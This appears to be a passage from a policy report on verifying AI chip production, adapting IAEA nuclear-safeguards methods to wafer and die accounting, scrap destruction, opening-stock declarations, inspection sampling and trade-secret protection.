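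A falsely scrapped wafer is more useful to a cheat the further it has moved through production. Early on, it contains nothing of value, and the fab would have to process it for months and hide the machine time to turn it into chips. After the last step, it needs no more processing and may be full of good dies. Controls should therefore get stricter as a wafer moves through the line, with extra scrutiny of any scrapping just before electrical test.

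A finished wafer may still have value after it is damaged. The example fab's dies are about 24 mm wide, so a straight crack across the middle would hit roughly a dozen of the wafer's 90 dies. Someone with the right equipment might still recover dies from the two halves.

Failed packages can also contain valuable parts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported that, after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, suppliers sent non-functional chips to China with memory stacks attached. The logic in these chips was worthless, but the buyers needed the memory. Patel and colleagues believe this route has since closed. An accounting system that stopped tracking a package as soon as its logic failed would have missed these shipments.

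### When scrap can leave the books

The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material once it determines that the material has been consumed, diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or made "practicably irrecoverable". The agency makes this decision, so an operator cannot remove material from the accounts just by calling it waste.

In a fab, a rejected wafer or die would therefore stay in the accounts until inspectors agreed that nobody could use it. It would move from "in progress" to "scrap awaiting destruction", and the total would not change. Only destruction would meet the standard, because dilution has no equivalent for dies, and a good die mixed with a thousand bad ones still works.

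A state that has accepted the IAEA's additional protocol must report where certain waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium is, and whether anyone processes it further, even after safeguards on that waste have ended. A chip agreement could require similar reports if a fab stored its rejects or sold them to a recycler instead of destroying them.

The IAEA also lets states request exemptions for small quantities and some special uses, but exempted material must come back under safeguards if the state stores or processes it with safeguarded material. Fabs would want a similar exemption for dies that engineers cut open to study defects. A laboratory could hold a few exempt dies, but they would return to the accounts if they went back to the packaging plant.

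### Destroying scrap under supervision

Inspectors would first need to confirm that they were watching the right objects. For a whole wafer, they would read the mark, match it to the scrap record and check that the surface pattern fitted the declared design and production stage. Otherwise, the operator could destroy a cheap blank with a copied number and keep the original. For failed dies, they would compare the used film with the wafer's test map. The scrap would have to stay in a locked and monitored store until these checks were done.

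The quantities are manageable. The example fab's 700 scrapped wafers would fill 28 carriers and weigh about 90 kg. A full-thickness silicon die of 600 mm² weighs about 1.1 g, so 418,500 failed dies would weigh around 450 kg. Inspectors would need to visit only every month or two to watch a machine grind all of this up, provided the store remained secure between visits. Fabs also have a commercial reason to destroy rejects thoroughly, because a competitor could study them to learn about the chip designs.

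Weighing the powder afterwards would help catch mistakes but would do little to catch cheating, because an operator could replace a missing die with the same weight of ordinary silicon. Unlike with plutonium powder, chemical analysis would not help, because it could not show whether the dies had worked. The important checks therefore have to happen before grinding.

US security practice offers some precedents. The Defense Department's Trusted Foundry programme, which began with IBM in 2004, accredits companies that design, make, package and test chips for sensitive military systems. It requires an assured chain of custody, which shows that leading chipmakers can accept outside controls on how they handle products between stages. The National Security Agency has required solid-state storage devices to be destroyed by reducing them to particles about 2 mm across. At that size, one of the example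 fab's dies would become about 150 pieces.

Both precedents have a different purpose from an arms-control agreement. The Trusted Foundry programme protects the US government's chips from theft and tampering, and the destruction standard protects data. In each case, the company and the government want the controls to work. Under a chip agreement, foreign inspectors would have to confirm that the scrap was genuine, possibly in a fab whose government wanted to keep some of it.

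## The opening stock: chips made before accounting begins

Checks on dies and scrap can start only when inspectors arrive. By then, a country may already hold millions of dies, and every later balance depends on what it declares on the first day.

Suppose the state that hosts the example fab has 2 million good dies in storage when accounting begins, but declares only 1.5 million. Over the next year the fab makes 5.02 million good dies, and 4.9 million leave the declared store. The books show 1.5 + 5.02 − 4.9 = 1.62 million dies, and inspectors count 1.62 million, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. The hidden half million is missing from both the opening and closing inventories, so it cancels out every year.

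The hidden dies would show up if the state sent them to a declared packaging plant, because the plant would then produce more accelerators than its declared supply of dies allowed. To use them without detection, the state would need a secret packaging line and an undeclared supply of memory.

Inspectors can count all 30,000 wafers still on the production line on the first day, but chips that have already left the fab are harder to account for. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a state submits its initial report, a list of all its nuclear material. They can check that the list is correct by measuring what is on it, but they need evidence of what the state produced in the past to check that it is complete.

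### South Africa's surviving records

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and melted the uranium into ingots. It included the ingots in its initial report without revealing their history. The IAEA had to work out whether South Africa's enrichment plants had made more uranium than the report listed.

South Africa first offered only the operating records of its closed Pilot Enrichment Plant. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the inspectors wanted more and obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant, and the history of uranium imports and transfers. They compared power use, the periods when equipment was running, and registers of material entering and leaving. For the pilot plant, these records agreed with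 one another and with the declared production over fifteen years.

The inspectors also had a physical check. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates some of this in its product and leaves the rest in depleted uranium, known as tails:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails

In an invented example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contains 711 kg of uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.45% uranium-235, they hold about 449 kg of it, so about 262 kg must have gone into the product. An error of only 0.025 percentage points in the tails measurement would change that result by 25 kg, which is one significant quantity.

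The material balances for both South African enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies. The pilot plant's operator had accounted for the enriched product properly but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the tails, because the tails were worth little. The IAEA thought poor accounting might explain the discrepancies, and set aside the operator's old figures for material unaccounted for (MUF) as too uncertain. A fab has a similar incentive to keep better records of its good dies than of its failed ones.

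In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. South Africa disclosed its weapons programme in March 1993. By September 1993, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount, once the uranium used in weapons was counted. Work on low-enriched uranium was still under way.

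This outcome depended partly on luck. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many from the mid-1970s. In recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a speaker says inspectors could assess the plants' past production only because those records had survived. The government also gave the team access to every site it asked to see, but withheld shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities. China might have the same reason to withhold records of chips it bought through front companies.

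### North Korea's contradictory samples

North Korea's initial report, submitted in May 1992, was surprisingly open in some respects. It listed a reprocessing plant and several reactors that the IAEA had not officially known about, according to a United Nations history. North Korea said it had separated plutonium at the plant only once, in 1990, and presented the plutonium and the liquid waste for inspection.

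Laboratory analysis contradicted this account. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists two main problems. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste could not both have come from the single declared campaign.

Inspectors could detect this because plutonium's composition depends on how and when it was made. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 and other heavy isotopes build up in it. After separation, plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the ratio of the two indicates when the plutonium was separated. North Korea could not make the samples match false records.

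The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The IAEA could say only that North Korea might have additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". To narrow this down, it asked to visit two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea had allowed a brief visit to one of them, but the inspectors saw only the ground floor of the building, and later information indicated that it had a basement. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

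The uncertainty persisted in May 1994, when the agency's director general, Hans Blix, warned that inspectors had not been able to take samples properly and might no longer be able to verify whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from a reactor (*U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*, Los Angeles Times, 1994).

### Foreign-made dies in China's stock

China's opening stock would include dies that TSMC made for Huawei without knowing the real customer. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied any links to Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. A report quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* put the number at more than 2 million.

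Epoch AI put the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million in 2026. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that would buy 50,000 wafers with about 4 million candidate dies. The lower estimate would then imply a yield of 50%, and the higher one 73%. With the defect density cited earlier for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the Poisson model gives a yield of 55%, or 2.2 million good dies. This is closer to the lower estimate, but a different wafer price would change the result. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote of only "thousands" of wafers, but 2.9 million dies would need at least 36,000.

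TSMC's sales records, which China does not control, could settle the number of wafers. They would be equally useful for counting wafers sold to other Chinese customers. A source cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) said some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until new US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, although Reuters, which reported the story, could not verify the arrangements. Records of recent orders may also be better, because a US rule announced in January 2025 made chipmakers vet their customers and report on them to the US government, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains.

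### SMIC's past output

SMIC's output is harder to establish because there is no foreign seller to ask. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers of Ascend dies by October 2024. At SMIC's reported yields of 20–40%, 20,000 wafers would give at least 320,000 good dies, and 50,000 could give up to 1.6 million.

Estimates of finished accelerators also vary. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the two-die 910C. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is similar, at 800,000. By Patel and colleagues' numbers, the accelerators Huawei shipped in those two years contain about 2 million logic dies from TSMC and SMIC combined.

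A rough material balance suggests that Huawei could have had anywhere from almost no unused dies to over 3 million at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. Adding their estimate of 2.9 million dies from TSMC and subtracting the 2 million in finished accelerators leaves 3.4 million, even without counting SMIC's output in 2024. But if TSMC supplied only 2 million and a quarter of the accelerators failed in packaging, Huawei would have used up the TSMC dies and needed about 600,000 more from SMIC.

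Memory limits how many of these dies could have become working accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks directly, so its records would be another check from outside China.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This would add about 3 million dies to the finished stock, since the 910C and the newer Ascend 950 each have two logic dies. Epoch AI also assumes in its model that the stockpile of foreign wafers and memory will run out during the year. If an agreement began in 2027, most of the TSMC dies would already be inside accelerators, spread across data centres.

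### Smuggled accelerators

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from the Georgetown think tank CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is close to the median estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), where the 90% range is 211,000 to 1.09 million.

Epoch AI combined two simulations. The first starts with known cases of diversion, totalling about 157,000 chips, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

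Two companies account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the known diversion cases. In one case, US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, the evidence is essentially a material balance. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling but allows that none may have reached China.

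Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used press reports and a search of Chinese online marketplaces to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from that estimate and calculated that smuggled chips had the computing power of about 452,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The resale half of Epoch AI's model also follows the CNAS method, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

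Trade statistics offer a separate check, similar to comparing a nuclear shipper's records with the receiver's. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not show how many chips the servers contained.

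China's government may not know how many smuggled chips are in the country, since they passed through brokers to many buyers. Its initial declaration could therefore be wrong even if it did not intend to cheat. Serial numbers would help only if inspectors checked the chips themselves. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress cites an investigation that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection.

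### The uncertainty in dies

The next table converts each part of the stock into logic dies. Its first row uses H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's H100. The conversion for smuggled chips assumes that half of those from 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, which have two logic dies each.

| Part of China's stock | Estimate | Basis | Approximate logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|
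| Legal imports | 460,000 H100-equivalents (395,000–570,000) | Sales data | 2 million |
| Smuggled accelerators, 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | Simulations based on known cases and sellers | 600,000 (270,000–1.4 million) |
| Finished Ascends, 2024–25 | 1.0–1.3 million | Press reports and supply-chain estimates | 1.7–2.0 million |
| Unused Ascend dies, end of 2025 | No reliable central figure | Estimated supply minus estimated use | 0–3.4 million |

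In the worst case, the uncertainty in smuggled chips and unused Ascend dies adds up to about 4.5 million dies. The example fab would need nine years to hide that many by understating its yield by five percentage points.

ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are in other countries, and Chinese companies rent them remotely. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The host country, not China, would have to declare chips rented abroad.

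### Rebuilding a fab's past output

To check a declaration of past production, inspectors could ask a fab for the same range of evidence that South Africa provided. The best records would be those with a copy outside the country.

| Record | What it could show | How easily the state could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of blank wafers | The maximum number of wafer starts | Hard if foreign suppliers have their own records |
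| Mask orders | Which designs the fab could print, and from what date | Easy if the fab or a domestic firm made the masks |
| Machine logs | How many times each layer was printed | Possible, but many logs would have to agree |
| Electrical test data | The number of good dies | Easy, unless a foreign customer has a copy |
| Memory purchases | The maximum number of accelerators that use that memory | Hard for foreign memory |

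Epoch AI estimates TSMC's past wafer output by dividing the company's published revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. Inspectors could do the same for SMIC if it disclosed its revenue by process, but they still wouldn't know which designs were on the wafers or how many dies worked.

These gaps matter more than errors in the number of wafers. Suppose inspectors are estimating how many good dies the example fab made in one past year, when it started 120,000 wafers. A 2% error in wafer purchases would change the estimate by about 100,000 dies, while a five-point error in yield would change it by 502,000. If the fab also made phone chips, a ten-point error in the share of wafers used for accelerators would have the same effect as the yield error. Over three years, a constant five-point error in yield would add up to 1.5 million dies.

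Consistent records would also be less reassuring than they were in South Africa, because a government could falsify a fab's digital records with software. As soon as negotiations begin, states could reduce this risk by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, a short code that would no longer match the data if anyone edited them. This would reveal later changes, but not false entries made before the deposit.

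No laboratory test could fill the gap as isotopes did in North Korea. A die has no isotopic clock, and its silicon does not change in a way that shows how many similar dies the fab made. Physical examination can sometimes identify the manufacturer, however. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made it, although earlier reports had credited SMIC. Failed dies would be the closest equivalent to uranium tails, but a fab has probably destroyed most of them.

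The identity codes on existing chips might provide a statistical substitute. During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If numbers run in sequence from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of k items is m, the estimated total is:

N = m + m/k − 1

If inspectors read the codes on 50 accelerators and the highest production lot number was 4,900, they would estimate 4,900 + 4,900/50 − 1 = 4,997 lots, or about 125,000 wafers at 25 per lot. The estimate would work only if the fab had numbered its lots in order and had not used the same sequence for other products. A government could order the fab to change its numbering in future, but would have trouble altering the codes on chips already sold.

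### How ageing shrinks the problem

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so any that North Korea hid in 1992 is still usable. AI accelerators lose their importance far faster, mainly because newer ones are much more powerful.

One million hidden Ascend dies would be enough for at most 500,000 910Cs, equivalent to about 384,000 H100s. That is 1.7% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents by 2028, when the same dies would equal about 0.4% of a year's production.

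The hidden stock would remain much more important relative to China's own output. It would equal about 44% of Huawei's estimated production in 2026, and still around 38% in 2028 if Huawei relied on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. An agreement that limited new chips would slow the stock's ageing further, because there would be fewer new accelerators to make the old ones obsolete.

Accelerators also wear out. ChinaTalk's estimate does not subtract chips that have burnt out, so the working stock is probably somewhat smaller. If 5% failed each year, about 77% would still work after five years. Unused dies in dry storage would hardly wear out, although they would still need compatible memory. Inspectors could stop worrying about the old stock sooner if the agreement treated only a large number of missing chips as significant.

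## Inspections, sampling and trade secrets

After inspectors have an opening figure, they still have to check a fab whose contents change every hour. They might reasonably read the marks on all 30,000 wafers in the example fab once a year, but doing so on every visit would take too long, so most inspections would rely on a random sample.

### How many wafers to check

The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

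n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the group that inspectors are sampling from, and n is the number they should check, rounded up. β is the risk they accept of missing a diversion, so a 90% chance of detection means β = 0.1. D is the smallest number of missing or falsified items that would add up to at least M, the amount inspectors want to detect. They find D by dividing M by x, the average amount in each item, and rounding up.

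In the example fab, an average finished wafer has 45 good dies. If inspectors wanted to detect the loss of 13,500 good dies, D would be 13,500/45 = 300 wafers. For 900 good dies, D would be 20 wafers.

A random sample of n wafers from a population of N includes any particular wafer with probability n/N, so it misses a given false wafer with probability 1 − n/N. It misses all D false wafers with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The table applies it to the example fab's 30,000 wafers at the three detection levels that the IAEA commonly uses.

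| Wafers missing or swapped | Good dies when finished | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 13,500 | 23 | 70 | 230 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 67 | 208 | 683 |
| 20 | 900 | 333 | 1,022 | 3,263 |

Inspectors who checked 230 wafers, less than 1% of the stock, would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of 300 false ones. For the same chance, they would need to check 3,263 wafers if only 20 were false, and 27,000 if only one was, which is almost as much work as reading them all. Sampling is therefore good at catching large diversions between full counts, but usually only a full count would reveal a gap of 20 wafers, like the one in the earlier monthly balance.

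The sample also grows with the stock if D stays the same. If inspectors treated two connected buildings with 70,000 wafers as one area, they would need to check 536 wafers to detect a loss of 300.

Wafers sit in carriers, so the work of an inspection depends mainly on how many carriers someone has to fetch. Once a carrier is at the reader, reading all its marks takes little extra time. A random sample of 230 wafers would come from about 210 of the example fab's 1,200 carriers. If the operator swapped one wafer in each of 300 carriers, reading ten whole carriers would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding a swap. But if the operator swapped the entire contents of 12 carriers, inspectors would need to read 210 for the same chance. A careful cheat would choose the second method, so inspectors should plan for it.

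To find wafers that were never on the fab's list, inspectors would also have to choose carriers on the floor and check them against it. If 300 undeclared wafers were circulating among the 30,000 declared ones, a random sample of 232 wafers would have a 90% chance of including at least one. Such sampling works only if the inspectors can reach every place where a carrier might be waiting.

### Checking what is on the wafer

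These figures assume that inspectors recognise a false wafer whenever they pick one. Detection requires both selecting a false item and identifying it, and the IAEA treats the chances of each separately. If a check recognised false wafers only half the time, a sample of 230 would have a 68% chance of revealing at least one of 300 false wafers, and inspectors would need 459 checks to get back to 90%. A mark reader always detects an empty slot, but it cannot detect a worthless wafer with a copied number, however large the sample. Some checks therefore have to establish that a wafer carries the declared design and has reached the declared stage of production.

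Inspectors could use optical checks to help confirm that a patterned wafer matches its declared product. They could compare the size and spacing of the dies with the declaration, which would easily distinguish a 600 mm² accelerator die from a 140 mm² phone chip. Large blocks of memory and repeated processing units also tend to look different from the circuits around them. But visible light cannot resolve the smallest features of an advanced chip, and new layers can hide older ones. Inspectors might be unable to distinguish two accelerators with similar floor plans, and a wafer that has not yet received its first pattern has no design to check.

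Inspectors have to wait longer for electrical checks, because the transistors can't be measured until the fab has added some wiring. Fabs often put small test structures in the strips between dies, and the saw destroys these structures when it later cuts the dies apart. Measuring them would show that the wafer had been through a working process, but not which chip was on it, since the same structures can sit beside any design. A tester can run the chip itself only when the wiring is nearly complete. The tester's needles also touch the wafer's surface, so a fab would not want inspectors to probe many unfinished wafers.

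Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by noting the numbers of certain wafers in mid-process and examining the same wafers when they reach electrical test. If the inspectors read the number of every wafer in a carrier, the operator would not know which ones they planned to follow. However, the delay between the two checks could be almost three months in the example fab, which might give an operator who had moved the real wafers to a hidden line time to bring them back.

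The IAEA often divides a sample among two or three methods, using the most precise one as little as possible. Inspectors at a fab could do the same by reading every mark in 210 carriers, photographing 230 of the wafers, and following 70 of those to electrical test. If there were 300 fakes good enough to pass the optical check, the last group alone would have a 50% chance of including at least one.

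### Random inspections and mailbox declarations

The IAEA's model agreement requires at least a week's notice of a routine inspection at most nuclear plants, and at least 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. With a week's notice, a fab operator who was 300 wafers short could write them off as scrap or bring them back.

The model agreement also lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice. For fuel fabrication plants, the agency developed short-notice random inspections. These rely on mailbox declarations, in which the operator sends agreed details of its operations to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. The operator must submit these records before it learns when inspectors will come, so it cannot adjust them to fit what the inspectors will find.

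Baker suggests a related rule that would require storage sites to hold AI chips for a minimum period before shipping them. Otherwise, a site could always tell inspectors that the chips they asked for had just left.

No fab makes such declarations to an inspectorate, but most of the necessary data already exist in its execution system. A daily routine could work like this:

1. At midnight, the system lists every wafer by number, with its carrier, location, declared product and last completed step. It also lists the day's starts, finished wafers and scrap.
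2. The fab sends the list to the mailbox within an hour. If it wants to keep the list in the building, it sends only a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
3. The fab keeps finished and scrapped wafers on site for three days. It finishes about 310 wafers a day, so about 930 would be waiting at any time.
4. The inspectorate chooses dates at random. Inspectors give two hours' notice, collect the latest list when they arrive and check it against the fingerprint.
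5. They choose carriers from the list and from the floor. Machine logs account for movements since midnight.
6. They compare the marks with the list, and the list with those of earlier days. A wafer on Monday's list but not on Tuesday's should be among the finished or scrapped wafers.

The number of visits needed depends on how long the evidence lasts. Suppose inspectors come on 12 random days a year and have a 90% chance of noticing a 300-wafer shortage if there is one that day. They would have a 95% chance of catching a shortage that lasted 90 days, a 60% chance for 30 days, and a 3% chance for a single day. An operator would therefore want to remove wafers and record them as scrap on the same day. Holding scrap for three days makes this harder, but inspectors would still be unlikely to come in that time, so scrap would still need routine checks before it is destroyed.

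The mailbox would also make it harder for two fabs to share wafers to pass inspections. To catch nuclear operators who borrow material for an inspection, the IAEA can inspect both plants at once or, at fuel fabrication plants, use short-notice random inspections. Inspectors with daily lists from two fabs could see immediately if the same wafer number appeared in both. To hide the borrowing, the operator would have to re-mark the wafers before the inspection.

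If the operator enters false records from the start, inspectors still have to examine wafers to discover this, which requires access to the fab.

### How inspectors gained access to centrifuge plants

Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with factories whose operators guard their technology closely. A gas centrifuge plant enriches uranium in halls of fast-spinning machines connected in groups called cascades. The machines' design has commercial value and could help another state make bomb material, so letting inspectors study it would itself create a proliferation risk.

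*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) says that disagreements among states and inspectorates delayed a model safeguards approach for gas centrifuge enrichment plants by more than a decade. Access to sensitive areas was a particular problem. In November 1980, six holders of the technology began the Hexapartite project with the IAEA and Euratom. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that they settled on limited-frequency unannounced access after two and a half years of study.

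The approach applies to plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less. Inspectors do part of their work outside the cascade halls and can enter the halls a limited number of times at short notice. Inside, they may look around, measure radiation, take samples of nuclear material, wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, and apply or check seals. The number of visits and the permitted activities depend on the plant's design and operation. The purpose is to detect in good time the diversion of one significant quantity of uranium, including secret production at a higher enrichment than declared.

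This compromise works because inspectors can learn what they need without opening a centrifuge. They may see rearranged pipes, and particles wiped from a surface can reveal uranium more enriched than the operator has declared, even weeks later. A fab has no equivalent test, because the outside of a lithography machine carries no trace of the chips it printed last month. A brief visit would therefore reveal much less about past production, and inspectors would depend more on the wafers present that day and on the operator's logs.

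### What a fab would show and hide

A fab's secrets include its process recipes (the settings for each machine at each step), the layouts of its customers' chips, its yields, and often its customers' identities. A version of limited-frequency access could protect some of these much better than others.

| Secret | What inspectors would need | What the fab could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Process recipes | Proof that a machine is present and working, and which wafers it has processed | Temperatures, gases, timings and other settings |
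| Factory layout | Access to every room, door and track that wafers could use | Special modifications to machines |
| Chip layouts | Confirmation that a wafer matches the declared design | The image used for the comparison |
| Yields | The number of good and failed dies | The causes of the failures |
| Customer identities | A consistent code for each product | The customer's name, unless inspectors need its records |

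Recipes are the easiest to protect. The operator could cover screens and remove settings from the logs before inspectors saw them, because the wafer balance does not depend on settings such as furnace temperature. For chip layouts, a machine could compare each wafer with a stored reference image and display only "match" or "no match". The IAEA already uses some measurements this way, to answer a yes-or-no question about an item. But both sides would have to trust the machine. The operator would worry that it secretly saved the images, and the inspectors would worry that the operator had rigged it to always report a match.

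Yields are much harder to hide, because inspectors can calculate them from the accounts. The example fab's starts, scrap and wafers in progress would show that it loses 7% of its wafers on the line and takes about three months to finish the rest. If inspectors count failed dies as well as good ones, they also know the die yield. A fab could keep these figures from its competitors only if the inspectorate kept them confidential.

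Nuclear safeguards agreements include rules to protect trade secrets. An IAEA safeguards document reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) limits specific information from safeguards to the agency's board and to staff who need it for their duties. Publishing more than summary lists requires the consent of every state directly concerned. An agreement published by the UK government (2024) requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

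The IAEA's additional protocol also lets a state request managed access, meaning arrangements that protect commercially sensitive information. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A chip agreement would need a similar condition, because otherwise an operator could keep inspectors out of any room by claiming that it contained trade secrets.

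In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers having data centre operators report their hardware confidentially to a central authority. Krawec thinks confidentiality might make AI developers more willing to take part, but rates the idea's feasibility as low because it would need an international body with the power to demand the reports. Collecting daily wafer lists from fabs would require the same kind of body, and the lists would probably be more sensitive because they would show a factory's performance as well as its stock.

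Choosing inspectors could be as contentious as choosing which rooms they inspect. People who can recognise a suspicious process step can usually also tell which steps are commercially valuable, and many of them have worked for a competing chipmaker. The IAEA proposes inspectors to a state, which can refuse them. Under a similar rule, China would probably reject former employees of American chip companies, while the United States might doubt a team with no experience of advanced fabs. Barring inspectors from working in the industry for some years after an inspection would help protect trade secrets, but it would also make experts harder to recruit.

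### Cleanrooms and interruptions

People shed particles that can ruin dies, so inspectors would have to wear full cleanroom suits and bring only equipment that the fab had cleaned and approved. They could not open a carrier on an ordinary table to look at the wafers.

Inspectors could do most of their work without walking among the machines. The fab could connect their mark reader and optical scanner to its overhead track, which would deliver carriers there as it does to any other machine. The inspectors would still need to enter the cleanroom sometimes to look for undeclared carriers and confirm that the track reached every area.

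If each of 210 carriers took five minutes at the reader, including loading, one reader would need 17.5 hours and four readers would need a little over four hours. The effect on production could be small. With 12 inspections a year, a typical carrier in the example fab would be on the line for about three of them during its three months there, with a 17.5% chance of selection each time. Even if every selection delayed a carrier by an hour, the average delay would be about half an hour in three months.

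Some inspection delays would harm a fab more than the average delay. Some wafers must reach the next machine within a few hours, or exposure to air or moisture will damage their surface. A delay at the busiest machines would also cost more than one elsewhere, because the fab cannot easily make up the lost time. Inspectors could agree to read time-critical carriers after the next safe step. The fab could mark the time-critical wafers in its midnight list, before it knew about the inspection, so that an operator could not falsely claim that a missing carrier was time-critical.

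### What inspections would cost

Baker compared the burden of AI inspections with the burden states already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. Baker concluded that the number of AI data centres could grow considerably before their inspections outnumbered the IAEA's.

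Baker also estimated that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a violation, assuming that 2.5 billion chips existed and a violation needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them. For comparison, the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items, by Baker's rough figures. Baker put the cost of production lost to interruptions at 0.002% of gross world product for nuclear plants and 0.006% for AI data centres, on deliberately cautious assumptions.

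The estimates are for data centres and provide little information about fabs. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern factories. He assumes that inspectors can verify output without interrupting production, perhaps by monitoring what goes into and out of the machines. If that assumption is wrong, Baker writes, "costs could be much higher".

The IAEA's workload has barely changed since then. Xinhua reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

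A rough estimate of inspection effort at a fab can use person-days, each of which is one inspector at a site for up to eight hours. If the example fab receives 12 random inspections a year, each with four inspectors for two days, and one full count with ten inspectors for five days, the total is 96 + 50 = 146 person-days. The IAEA's ceiling for routine inspections is 50 person-days a year at a reactor and at least 450 at a large plant that handles plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the fab's total would fall between the two.

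Twenty such fabs would need 2,920 person-days a year, about a fifth of the IAEA's 2023 figure, although the comparison is loose because the IAEA's calendar days include travel and rest. Keeping two inspectors at each fab for one shift every day would take 14,600 person-days, about as much as the agency's entire field effort. Packaging plants and memory factories would add to both totals. The inspection workload therefore looks manageable unless the agreement requires a permanent presence. If inspectors had to stop the line, the lost production could easily cost more than the inspectors themselves.

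### What inspection China accepts

In 1985 China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that had not submitted any civilian plants for inspection. It then surprised other governments by announcing that it would offer some, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Its voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA dates from September 1988 and, according to the agency's treaty list, entered into force a year later.

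According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA applied safeguards in 2022 to two of the facilities that China has offered, a power reactor and an enrichment plant. The Hiroshima for Peace list for 2019 also included a research reactor. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states.

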